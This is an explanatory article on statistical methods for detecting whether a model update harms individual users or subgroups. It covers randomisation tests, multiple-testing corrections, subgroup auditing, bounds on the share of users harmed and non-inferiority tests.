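| Null hypothesis | Assignments with a statistic this high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody lost | 50,388 | 0.019 |
| At most one user lost | 125,970 | 0.047 |
| At most two users lost | 293,930 | 0.109 |

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the update harmed at least two users. Repeating the calculation for other values of c shows that at least two users lost 1 point or more, and at least one lost 2 points or more.

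The developer can make all of these statements at once with 95% confidence, without correcting for how many there are. The p-value for each hypothesis is the largest that any pattern of effects allowed by the hypothesis would give. If a hypothesis is true, the real pattern is one of those it allows, so the p-value for the hypothesis is at least as large as the p-value for the real pattern. The developer can therefore reject a true hypothesis only if the p-value for the real pattern is 0.05 or less, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This condition is the same for every k and c, so the chance of making any false rejection stays at or below 5% however many values the developer tries.

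In another simulation by Caughey and colleagues, 95% of 120 units gained 2 points and the rest lost 50. With 80 of the units treated, the 90% lower bound on the number that gained averaged about 36 and reached 60 in some draws. Reversing the signs gives an update that makes 114 users worse off by 2 points each and six better off by 50 each, for an average gain of 0.6. A lower bound of 36 harmed users is far below the true 114, but it would be enough to show a developer that the higher average was misleading.

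### Chromosome damage from benzene

The main worked example in Caughey and colleagues' paper uses data that Tunca and Egeli published in 1996 on shoe workers exposed to benzene. Caughey and colleagues matched 20 of the workers to 20 nearby residents on age, smoking and alcohol intake, and treated exposure as random within the matched sample. The outcome was the percentage of cells with gaps in their chromosomes.

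With s = 10, they concluded with 90% confidence that exposure would harm at least 15 of the 40 people. It would raise the share of damaged cells by at least 5 percentage points in at least nine of them. The largest effect was at least 14.2 points, compared with bounds of 11.3 from the difference in means and 11.1 from the Wilcoxon test. The gap was wider for chromosome breaks, a different kind of damage, where the bounds were 5.9 points with the Stephenson statistic, 2.0 with the difference in means and 0.001 with Wilcoxon.

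Benzene sharply raised the average damage, so this example does not show that the method can find a harmed minority when most people gain. The workers' exposure was also not random, so the confidence levels are valid only if the matching accounted for that.

The count of 15 was also out of a possible 20. The method's evidence about effects comes only from the treated group, so it cannot count more harmed units than that group contains. If only 10% of users in a test get the new version, the method cannot show that the update harmed more than 10% of all users in the test.

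For small treated groups, Caughey and colleagues suggest swapping the two versions' labels and reversing the signs of the outcomes. A test for harm then checks whether old-version users hold too many of the highest scores. This version can also detect a loss that moves a very satisfied user down to the middle of the ranking.

### Using both groups of users

The original method is also cautious because it allows for the possibility that every user with a large effect was in the treated group, which random assignment makes very unlikely. If an update would harm 100 of 1,000 users and a random half of the 1,000 get it, about 50 of those 100 will be in that half. The chance of more than 60 is under 2%.

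Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects in various experiments*, propose two ways to use this fact. One is to run the test twice, once as usual and once with the labels swapped. The usual test gives a lower bound on the number of new-version users the update harmed, and the swapped test gives a lower bound on the number of old-version users it would have harmed. If each bound has 95% confidence, their sum is a lower bound on the number across both groups, with at least 90% confidence.

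The alternative uses only one group. The analyst works out how many of the harmed users could plausibly have been assigned to that group, tests against that smaller number, and adds to the p-value the small chance that the split was more extreme.

Chen and Li applied both methods to the teacher-training experiment from the previous section. With s = 6 and 90% confidence, the original method showed that at least 37.8% of the teachers benefited. Adding the bounds for the two groups raised that minimum to 52.4%, and the one-group method gave 46.4%.

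Neither method is always better. When Chen and Li tripled the spread of the trained teachers' scores without changing their mean, the one-group method showed that at least 70 teachers benefited, while the two-group method showed only that at least 54 did. They recommend adding the two bounds by default because this needs no tuning.

### Assignment within strata

Developers often randomise separately within strata such as countries or subscription plans, and sometimes give the new version to a different share of users in each stratum. Assignment is then exchangeable within a stratum but not across all users. Su and Li extend the method to such experiments by ranking users within each stratum and adding up the strata's statistics.

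The k users with unlimited losses could be in any of the strata, so the analyst has to find the worst way of distributing them. Su and Li show that this is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items to get the most value within a weight limit. The number of steps in an exact solution grows with the square of the number of users, reaching roughly a trillion for a million users. A faster method needs only about a million steps for the same test, because its steps grow in proportion to the number of users. Its p-values are still valid but may be slightly too large.

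They tried the method on 512 daily smokers, each matched with two non-smokers. Assuming the matching removed all other differences, they concluded with 90% confidence that smoking raises blood cadmium in at least 30% of these 1,536 people.

### Combining several values of s

The choice of s can change the conclusion a great deal. Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, reanalysed the teacher-training experiment with Chen and Li's two-group method and four values of s. These are the 90% lower bounds on the share of teachers who benefited:

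| Statistic | Teachers who benefited, at least |
|---|---|
| s = 2 | 34% |
| s = 6 | 52% |
| s = 10 | 50% |
| s = 30 | 21% |
| All four combined | 50% |

An analyst who tried all four and reported the best would produce too many false alarms. The standard correction for four tests is to run each at a quarter of the significance level, which reduces power.

Kim and colleagues instead combine the statistics into one. They standardise each statistic using its mean and standard deviation over all possible assignments, take the largest, and compare it with the maxima that other assignments would give. This comparison accounts for the use of several statistics, so no further correction is necessary. In simulations with 100 units, small values of s were best for finding the largest effects when treated outcomes were tightly clustered, and large values were best when they were widely spread. The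 combined test did nearly as well as the best single value of s in both situations.

Kim and colleagues present the 50% figure for the teachers as evidence that about half of them benefited. But the figure comes from an analysis that treats all 233 teachers as one randomised group, although the experiment randomised them within seven research sites.

In an analysis by site, ordinary Stephenson scores give small sites very little weight because the scores grow so fast with the number of teachers. With s = 5, the top score is 3,876 at a site with 20 teachers but only 126 at a site with ten. Kim and colleagues therefore divide each rank by one more than the number of teachers at the site and raise the result to the power s − 1, which puts all sites on the same scale.

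With these scores, single values of s showed that 23% to 28% of teachers benefited. Combining the statistics after adding up the sites gave 31%, and combining them within each site first gave 34%. These lower figures are more reliable because they match how the experiment assigned teachers.

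## How is each user group tested, including groups nobody listed in advance?

A developer can test a listed group by running a randomisation test on its members alone, then correcting the result for the number of groups tested. To find harm in a group nobody listed, the developer has to search for it, and then needs either new users to test the group on or a method that accounts for the search.

### Harm to a member and harm on average

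Suppose the group is people who mostly use the model to write fiction. The developer can test the bounded null that the update harms none of them, or the group-average null that it does not harm them on average.

Rejecting the group-average null is the stronger finding, because it is evidence that fiction writers as a whole lost more than they gained. If the developer can reject only the bounded null, the harm may be limited to a single member or a subgroup, such as people who write fiction in Polish.

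The Stephenson rank sum can test the bounded null on a group's members just as it does on all users. The group-average null needs a different statistic, one that accounts for how much outcomes vary under each version.

### Why reshuffling can mislead about an average

As an earlier example showed, the ordinary randomisation test can report harm too often when fewer users are on the new version and its outcomes vary more. The same can happen within a group, for example when 100 members are on the new version and 900 on the old, and the update leaves their average rating unchanged but raises the standard deviation from 1 point to 2.

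The difference in means then has a standard error of about 0.20 points. But most of the ratings that the test reshuffles into the new-version group come from old-version users, whose ratings vary less, so the reshuffled differences have a standard error of only 0.12. The test therefore gives a p-value below 0.05 for any fall of 0.2 points or more, even though chance produces such a fall about one time in six.

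If ratings vary less under the new version, the error goes the other way and the test can miss real harm. Wu and Ding show that in large samples the problem disappears if outcomes are equally variable under both versions or if the versions have equal numbers of users.

The remedy is to divide the difference in means by its estimated standard error, which statisticians call studentising:

t = (new-version mean − old-version mean) ÷ √(S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀).

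Here S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the outcomes recorded under the new and old versions, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of users on each. The test recalculates t, including the standard error, for every reshuffle. In the example, it divides the observed difference by 0.20 and the reshuffled ones by about 0.12, which puts them on the same scale. The p-value for a difference of −0.2 becomes 0.16, the correct value.

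Chung and Romano (2013) proved in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that this works for two independent samples. The test's false-alarm rate is exactly right if both samples come from the same distribution, and approximately right in large samples if only their means are equal. Wu and Ding proved a similar result for randomised experiments, and theirs also covers the one-sided claim that an average effect is not negative. Their version is conservative because the standard error tends to be too large when effects differ between users.

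Studentising matters less for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user came back the next day. The average of such an outcome determines its variance, so if the averages are equal, the variances are too.

Small groups can still cause false alarms. The update in the earlier example usually saves users 2 minutes instead of 3, but one time in ten it saves them 13, so it is better on average. If a group has 20 members on each version, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 on the new version save only 2 minutes. Whenever this happens, the test reports harm, even with studentising.

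### Testing a list of groups

The developer can test listed groups in four steps:

1. Fix the groups, the outcome and the hypotheses before the test starts. Define the groups using earlier information, such as each user's country, subscription plan or main use of the model in the previous month.
2. Within each group, reshuffle the versions among its members, keeping the number on each version the same. If the developer randomised separately within strata, reshuffle only among group members in the same stratum. (If the developer assigned whole organisations, reshuffle organisations.)
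3. Calculate a p-value for each hypothesis. Testing both nulls in 20 groups makes 40 hypotheses.
4. Correct for the number of hypotheses.

Suppose an update harms none of 20 groups, and the developer tests each group at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Under the standard correction, known as Bonferroni's, each of 20 groups needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less (0.05 ÷ 20). Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as much. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a slightly easier cut-off than the one before, stopping at the first failure. With 20 groups, the start of the list might look like this:

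| Group | p-value | Holm's cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction writers | 0.0011 | 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.00250 | Reject |
| Users in Brazil | 0.0026 | 0.05 ÷ 19 = 0.00263 | Reject |
| Users on the free plan | 0.0040 | 0.05 ÷ 18 = 0.00278 | Stop |

Bonferroni's method would have missed the users in Brazil. To see why Holm's method is valid, suppose that m of the null hypotheses are true. When the developer reaches the first true one in the sorted list, at least m hypotheses remain, counting that one, so the cut-off is at most 0.05 ÷ m. The chance that any of the m true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most m × (0.05 ÷ m), or 5%. This limit holds even if the tests are not independent, so the groups can overlap.

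Such low cut-offs also require more reshuffles. With 10,000 reshuffles, a p-value near 0.0025 has a standard error of 0.0005, a fifth of the cut-off. With a million, the standard error falls to 0.00005.

### How small a loss can the test detect?

Suppose 100,000 users take part, half on each version, and outcomes vary equally under both. A one-sided test of the average has 80% power to detect a loss of

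(z + 0.84) × 2 ÷ √n

standard deviations, where n is the number of users in the group. The value of z is 1.64 for a single test at the 5% level and 2.81 at the stricter 0.25% level for one group among 20.

| Group's share of users | Number of users | Detectable loss, tested alone | Detectable loss, tested among 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.016 | Not applicable |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
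| 1% | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The average loss in a group containing 1% of users must therefore be about 15 times the average loss across all users before the test is equally likely to detect it. The group's size accounts for a factor of ten, and the correction for testing 20 groups raises that by about half. So dropping a few unimportant groups from the list helps much less than running a bigger test.

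If the 1% group lost 0.1 standard deviations, the test would detect the loss only about 11% of the time. Reaching 80% power would require about 5,300 members of the group, or 530,000 users in the whole test. So a high p-value for a small group is poor evidence that the group is safe.

### Losses spread over several groups

Holm's method can miss harm that is spread thinly over many groups. Suppose 10 of 20 non-overlapping groups each show a fall of 2 standard errors, while the others show gains. Each fall has a p-value of 0.023, far above the first cut-off, so Holm's method rejects nothing. But ten such falls would be very unlikely if the update harmed no group.

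Gail and Simon developed a test in 1985 that combines such evidence to detect whether a medical treatment helps some sets of patients and harms others, which they called a qualitative interaction. The test divides each group's estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. It adds up the squares separately for the groups that gained and the groups that lost, and takes the smaller total. With two groups, the test rejects at the 5% level only if one group gained and the other lost, each by more than 1.64 standard errors.

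The null of this test is that no two groups have effects of opposite sign, so it is true even if the update harms every group. A developer looking for harm should use only the total for the groups that lost. In the example this total is 10 × 2², or 40, and the p-value for the claim that no group lost on average is about 0.00005. This is strong evidence that the update harmed at least one group on average, but it doesn't identify which.

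Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, found that a test based on the range of the groups' effects has more power than the Gail and Simon test when a treatment harms only a few groups, and less power when it harms several.

### Group labels that the update can change

A developer often does not know a user's age and has to predict it from how the user writes. If the prediction uses chats from during the test, the update can change who is classified as a teenager, which makes the comparison unfair.

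Suppose each version has 1,000 teenage users and 9,000 adult users. On average, the teenagers would rate the old version 3.5 and the adults would rate it 4.0. A classifier labels everyone on the old version correctly. The new version replies more playfully, so 500 of its adults write more playfully too, and the classifier labels them as teenagers. The update also lowers every teenager's rating by 0.1 points but does not change the adults' ratings.

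| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Real teenagers' average rating | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| People labelled as teenagers | 1,000 teenagers | 1,000 teenagers and 500 adults |
| Average rating of people labelled as teenagers | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The update harmed every teenager, but the group labelled as teenagers appears to have gained 0.1 points. Reshuffling versions within this group does not correct the error, because the version a user received affected whether they were labelled a teenager. The same problem affects groups such as "people who used the model heavily during the test".

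Wu and Ding's results for separate strata require that the treatment does not affect which stratum a user is in. The developer can meet this condition by predicting age from chats before the test. Some predictions will be wrong, which will dilute any measured harm to real teenagers, but they will be wrong equally often for both versions. New users have no earlier chats, so they need a group of their own.

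### Searching for groups nobody listed

LinkedIn looks for uneven effects without listing any groups. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how the company compares the inequality of outcomes between the two versions in an A/B test. They measure it with the Atkinson index, which economists use for incomes:

A = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ (average of x),

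where x is a user's outcome, such as their number of sessions, and ε (which cannot be 1 in this formula) sets how much the company dislikes inequality. If one user has 16 sessions and another has 4, and ε is 0.5, the average square root is 3, which squares to 9. The average number of sessions is 10, so the index is 1 − 9/10, or 0.1. In other words, someone with this dislike of inequality would give up 10% of all sessions to have the rest shared equally.

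The null hypothesis is that the index is the same under both versions. The test divides the difference between the two index values by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, but the correct divisor is the square root of the variance. After a year of applying the method to thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that changes with no effect on a metric's average often still affect some users.

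The index measures inequality, so it can miss harm or change when nobody is harmed. An update that cuts everyone's sessions by a tenth leaves the index unchanged, as does one that makes two users swap places. An update that helps everyone but helps heavy users most can raise it. The test is therefore better for deciding which experiments to examine more closely than for showing that anyone was harmed.

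A developer could instead train a machine-learning model to predict each user's effect from their past behaviour, then average the predictions within groups. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that these averages can be badly wrong even when the training data come from a randomised experiment. Training optimises the model's accuracy across all users, so its errors may not cancel out within a small group.

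They checked this at the travel site Booking.com, using an early 2020 A/B test of a free benefit for people booking hotels. Each version had 18.5 million user sessions. For each country, they compared the average effect predicted by an existing model with the effect measured in the experiment. The null hypothesis was that the two were equal, and the test statistic was the gap between them divided by its standard error.

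The predictions varied much less between countries than the measured effects did. For the countries with the least data, the gaps between predicted and measured effects ranged from −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the measured effects, while for the five largest countries they stayed within 1 standard deviation. Some of the gap for small countries must come from noise in the measured effects, even though the company excluded countries with fewer than 10,000 sessions. But a model that pulls small groups towards the overall average tends to hide harm to them when most users benefit.

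The developer can still use predicted effects to decide which group to test. They can randomly split the users into two halves, search one half for a group that seems to have lost, and run the studentised test on members of that group in the other half. The developer may search thousands of groups but tests only one, so no correction for multiple testing is necessary. With 100,000 users, a 1% group has 500 members in the second half. If the search picks the right group, the test can detect a loss of about 0.22 standard deviations, which is about the same as if the group were one of 20 listed in advance and tested on all the users.

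A test can also check for harm to any large group without identifying the group. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) study an algorithm that is moved to a new setting, such as another hospital. Their null hypothesis is that performance does not fall by more than a set tolerance for any group above a minimum size. They point out that this test needs less data than finding everyone affected, because it only has to establish whether any such group was harmed beyond the tolerance.

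### Watching for harm as results arrive

The tests so far assume that the developer looks at the results once. A developer who recalculates an ordinary p-value every day, and stops when it falls below 0.05, will report harm from a harmless update if the test runs long enough.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. It also lets an auditor choose each test case after seeing the earlier ones' results. The null hypothesis is that the model reaches a required average score in every group of queries that exceeds a minimum size.

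The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against this hypothesis. Suppose the model must be right at least 83% of the time, and the auditor bets that in some group it is right only 63% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.37 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.18, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.76. If the model is right exactly 83% of the time, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the model is right only 58% of the time in the chosen group, reaching 20 takes roughly 18 answers.

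Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories. With this auditor, the most powerful version of the test adjusts its bets as it learns and allows for a slow start.

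The auditor can also test the opposite hypothesis, that its own search will find a failing group within a set number of cases. Rejecting this hypothesis means the model passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the auditor has used up those cases. The reliability of a pass also depends on the search. In their simulations, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models with a real weakness.

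This audit compares one model with a fixed standard, so a failure does not show that an update made anything worse. A developer could adapt it by giving both versions the same queries and scoring whether the new answer is at least as good as the old one. That would still measure answer quality rather than what happens to users.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) use reports of harm from users to find groups that a system harms more than others. For each group, the null hypothesis is that its share of the reports is no more than β times its share of users. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test is a bet that more than 20% of reports will come from that group. They run one bet per group and apply Bonferroni's correction, so with 29 groups and a 10% significance level, they reject a group's null hypothesis only if its stake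 reaches 290.

They applied this to reports of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

Dai and colleagues also simulated complaints from people refused a mortgage, covering 115 groups. If everyone who was refused a loan complained, the betting test needed an average of 519 reports to flag a first group at β = 1.2, and 9,977 at β = 1.8. At β = 1.2, the refusal rate among applicants with healthy finances in the groups flagged first was, on average, 1.65 times the overall rate for such applicants.

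The conclusion depends on how readily each group reports harm. If the test shows that a group sends at least 1.75 times its share of reports, and the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, then its risk of harm is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The method cannot detect harm that falls equally on every group, because each group's share of reports stays the same.

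An A/B test could help with both problems, because the developer could compare each group's complaint rate under the old and new versions. This comparison works only if the update does not change how willing people are to complain.

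## Does a test that finds no harm show that there is none?

A test that finds no harm does not show that there is none. A test of the bounded null assumes that the update harms nobody unless the data contradict this, so a developer who collects too little data will probably find no harm. Some harm also goes undetected however much data the developer collects. However, a developer can show that no listed group lost more than a set amount on average, using a test that starts by assuming that at least one group did.

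### A weak test is easy to pass

With two users on each version, only six assignments are possible, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6. The test therefore could not reject the bounded null at the 5% level even if the new version never worked.

Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose an update lowers every user's outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the developer tests for harm at the 5% level using the difference in means. The last column gives the results for a cruder measure that doubles the standard deviation while the loss stays the same size.

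| Users per version | Chance of finding no harm | Chance with the cruder measure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 70% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

If a company approves every update that passes this test, a team that wants to ship has a reason to run a small test with a poor measure.

### Harm that no A/B test can detect

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the old version and 80% with the new one. These figures fit both of the following updates, and everything in between:

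| | Nobody loses | As many lose as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with both versions | 80% | 60% |
| Satisfied only with the old version | 0% | 20% |
| Satisfied only with the new version | 0% | 20% |
| Satisfied with neither | 20% | 0% |

An A/B test can't tell these updates apart, because each user tries only one version. A larger test estimates the two 80% figures more precisely but does not narrow the range.

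In general, let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of users satisfied with the old and new versions, and let h be the share satisfied only with the old one. These are the users the update harms. All of them were satisfied with the old version, so h is at most p₀. All of them are dissatisfied with the new version, so h is also at most 1 − p₁. The remaining users who were satisfied with the old version, p₀ − h, are satisfied with both, so they cannot outnumber p₁. Together these give

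max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these bounds to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues.

A developer can narrow the range by using what they know about users. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the tightest possible bounds come from applying the formula separately to each type of user and averaging the results. Suppose 80% of users are coders and 20% write fiction:

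| | Coders | Fiction writers | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the old version | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Satisfied with the new version | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Share harmed, at least | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Share harmed, at most | 10% | 20% | 12% |

The range has narrowed from 0%–20% to 4%–12%, so the developer can be sure of some harm even though the overall average has not moved.

The lower bound rises above zero only if some type of user loses on average. Harm that is offset by gains among users of the same type does not raise it. The two bounds are equal only if, for every type of user, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the versions. In a simulation by Kallus, the bounds start at 0% and 50% and both reach 25% as the characteristics become better predictors.

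The developer could instead give each type of user the version that suits it better, so that coders keep the old version and fiction writers get the new one. Even then, up to 8% of users might be satisfied only with the version they did not get.

Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private company. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would slightly raise the share who found work within six months, so a policymaker might well do it. The lower bound on the share harmed by this change was zero when personal characteristics were left out. When they were included, the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval were both above zero. The same was true of replacing standard benefits with either kind of counselling. But the characteristics were weak predictors,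 so the ranges remained wide.

These findings hold even if the prediction of who loses is wrong. Kallus's method uses part of the data to predict which people lose on average and the rest to measure their loss. A wrong prediction means measuring the wrong people's loss, which makes the lower bound too low rather than too high. But the method cannot identify which individuals were harmed.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) derives similar bounds for harm that works through an intermediate step, and the exact share harmed is unknowable there too.

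The upper bound matters most to a developer who wants to show that an update harms nobody. It is zero only if, within every type of user, either nobody was satisfied with the old version or everybody is satisfied with the new one, and real products almost never meet that condition.

### Putting the burden of proof on the update

A developer can still rule out large average losses in listed groups. Makers of generic drugs face a similar task, because they must show that their product works like the original. Statisticians developed tests for this purpose, including those in Berger and Hsu (1996), *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*. For a model update, such a test has four steps:

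1. Before the experiment, list the groups and choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest average loss that will still count as no meaningful harm.
2. For each group, take as the null hypothesis that the group's average loss is at least the margin.
3. Subtract the group's old-version mean from its new-version mean, add the margin and divide by the standard error. In a large group, reject the null at the 5% level if the result is above 1.64.
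4. Declare the update safe only if every group's null is rejected.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 points and a group's average falls by 0.02. If the standard error is 0.04, the result is (0.1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.04 = 2, and the group passes. If the standard error is 0.06, the result is 1.33 and the group fails, so noisier data now make it harder for the update to pass.

Unlike the search for harm, this test needs no correction for multiple testing to limit false approvals, even with 20 groups. If the update is unsafe, at least one group has an average loss at least as large as the margin. The developer can approve the update only by wrongly rejecting that group's null, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Requiring the other 19 groups to pass as well can't raise that chance.

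In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple"* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger contrasts this intersection-union test with the union-intersection test, which rejects the overall null if any component test rejects, so each component test needs a stricter significance level.

Safe updates often fail the intersection-union test. Schultzberg and colleagues give the example of ten independent guardrail metrics, each with an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed. The chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. The same problem arises when every group of users, rather than every metric, has to pass.

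To give one group a chance P of passing when the update has no effect, the developer needs about

n = 2 × (1.64 + z)² ÷ m²

users per version in that group. Here m is the margin in standard deviations, and z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability P. For P = 80%, z is 0.84. With a margin of 0.1 and groups that do not overlap, the numbers are:

| Number of groups | Users per version in each group, for an 80% chance that all pass | Chance that all pass with 1,240 users per version in each group |
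|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,240 | 80% |
| 5 | 2,250 | 33% |
| 10 | 2,680 | 11% |
| 20 | 3,100 | 1% |

For all 20 groups to pass 80% of the time, each must pass about 98.9% of the time, which requires 3,100 users per version in each group. If groups overlap, the developer can use a correction that Schultzberg and colleagues prove works for any dependence between tests. It divides the 20% chance of failure equally, giving each group a 1% chance, and raises the requirement only to about 3,150.

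The smallest group usually determines the size of the experiment. If it contains 1% of users, the experiment needs 620,000 users to include 3,100 of the group's members for each version. If every group really lost 0.05 standard deviations, half the margin, the developer would need four times as many users for the same chance of approval.

A wider margin would reduce these numbers, so the margin needs a better justification than convenience. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) replied to Berger and Hsu that judging two drugs equivalent is a decision as well as an inference, and should take account of the losses from being wrong. By that reasoning, a medical chatbot should have a tighter margin than a chatbot that writes poems.

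Small losses can also add up over several updates. If each of ten updates lowers a group's outcomes by slightly less than 0.1 standard deviations, each loss is within the margin, but together they come to almost a full standard deviation. The developer can check for this by comparing the new version with one from several updates ago, if the older version is still running.

### The objection that somebody always loses

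The opposite objection, mentioned earlier, is that testing a bound of zero is pointless because every update to a popular product harms somebody. The premise is hard to deny. If an update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming each user independently, the chance that it harms none of a million users is about 1 in 22,000.

But the null that Caughey and colleagues test is about the users in the experiment, not all users of the product. With 1,000 users in the experiment, there is a 99% chance that this update harms none of them. Even when the null is false, the test does not automatically reject it. A trivial loss to one user in a million would almost never produce a low p-value, so the developer can still learn something from a rejection.

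The objection is right that "somebody lost" is a poor reason to withhold an update. A developer can replace the zero bound with a claim that could plausibly be true of a popular product:

| Claim | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | No user loses more than 0.5 points | Any number of users can lose up to 0.5 points |
| Quantile | At most 1,000 of a million users lose more than 0.5 points | Those 1,000 users can lose any amount |
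| Group average | No listed group loses on average | Members can lose if others in their group gain |

A tolerance can allow a great deal of harm in total. If a million users each lose 0.49 points, the claim in the table is still true. A tolerance also makes no difference for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user is satisfied, scored 1 or 0. A user can then lose only a full point or nothing, so allowing a loss of half a point is the same as allowing no loss.

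A quantile solves that problem by allowing a few exceptions, but it doesn't show who they are. The 1,000 users could include everyone who uses the model in a rare language, and the developer would have to test that group separately to find out.

Group averages depend on how the developer defines the groups. In the earlier example, the average across all users shows no loss, but coders lose 5 percentage points on average. However, the group-average claim is the only one of the three that the developer can usually test by taking harm as the null hypothesis and trying to reject it. An A/B test can find evidence against a tolerance or quantile claim, but it can rarely establish either, because some users' gains can hide other users' losses.

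### Should harm that nobody can observe affect decisions?

Some statisticians think decisions should not depend on comparing a user's outcome under one version with the outcome they would have had under the other, because nobody can observe both. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn have called basing decisions on this comparison "dangerously misguided".

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that it can also rank options in a circle. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have one of three treatments, with six possible outcomes numbered from worst to best.

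| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensive drug resistance (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multiple drug resistance (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

No matter how the outcomes pair up within patients, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. In the same way, if a developer ships any update that helps at least as many users as it harms, two updates could each pass and together leave two-thirds of users worse off than before the first one.

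Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a value and call a treatment harmful if it lowers the average value. This always produces a consistent ranking of treatments, but the ranking depends on the values chosen. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of values that both respect the order of the six outcomes. With one set, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last, while the other set reverses the whole ranking.

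The circle comes from counting winners and losers while ignoring how much each one won or lost. The bounded null with a bound of zero avoids it, because if neither of two successive updates makes any user worse off, the two together can't either.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend decisions that take individual harm into account. They prove that such decisions can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that forbids circular rankings, if each option includes what would have happened otherwise. Strong antibiotics instead of no treatment and strong antibiotics instead of weak ones then count as different options, so the ranking is no longer circular. A doctor who must choose one of the three treatments can also get a consistent ranking by comparing them all at once, but the order of two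 treatments may then depend on the third.

Koch and colleagues also discuss an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 or a 1 in 7 chance of death. If the outcomes of the two games are independent, switching to the safer game saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would otherwise have lived with probability 5/42. Someone who gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a death prevented would therefore choose the more dangerous game, which Gelman and Mikhaeil consider absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights could be reasonable for a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail, if bail prevents some rearrests but causes others.

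The roulette example is relevant to language models because their random answers can make even an update that changes nothing seem to harm some users. Comparing each user's chances of satisfaction, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose, avoids this result. Koch and colleagues object that a rule about outcomes can be extended to chances in several ways, some of which still lead to choosing the more dangerous game.

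Consistency does not make individual harm measurable. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, with two options, any decision rule whose value can always be estimated from experimental data makes the same choice as some rule that ignores what would have happened under the other option. So when a test compares an old version with a new one, concern for individual harm can change the decision only through quantities that the data leave uncertain.

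Suppose satisfaction rises from 80% to 85%, and the developer counts each loss as twice as bad as a gain is good. The share of users harmed could be from 0% to 15%, and the share who gain is 5 points higher. The net value of the update is therefore between +5 and −10 points, so the developer can't tell from the data whether to ship it. A developer who plans for the worst case would keep the old version, even though the new one has a higher average.

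Both sides can still accept a rejected bounded null as evidence of harm. If the users in the experiment are a random sample, rejection suggests that there is some score that fewer users reach with the new version than with the old. If so, the update lowers the average value for someone who cares only whether users reach that score, which is harm by Sawant and Stensrud's definition too.

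## What does the test require of the way users are assigned to versions?

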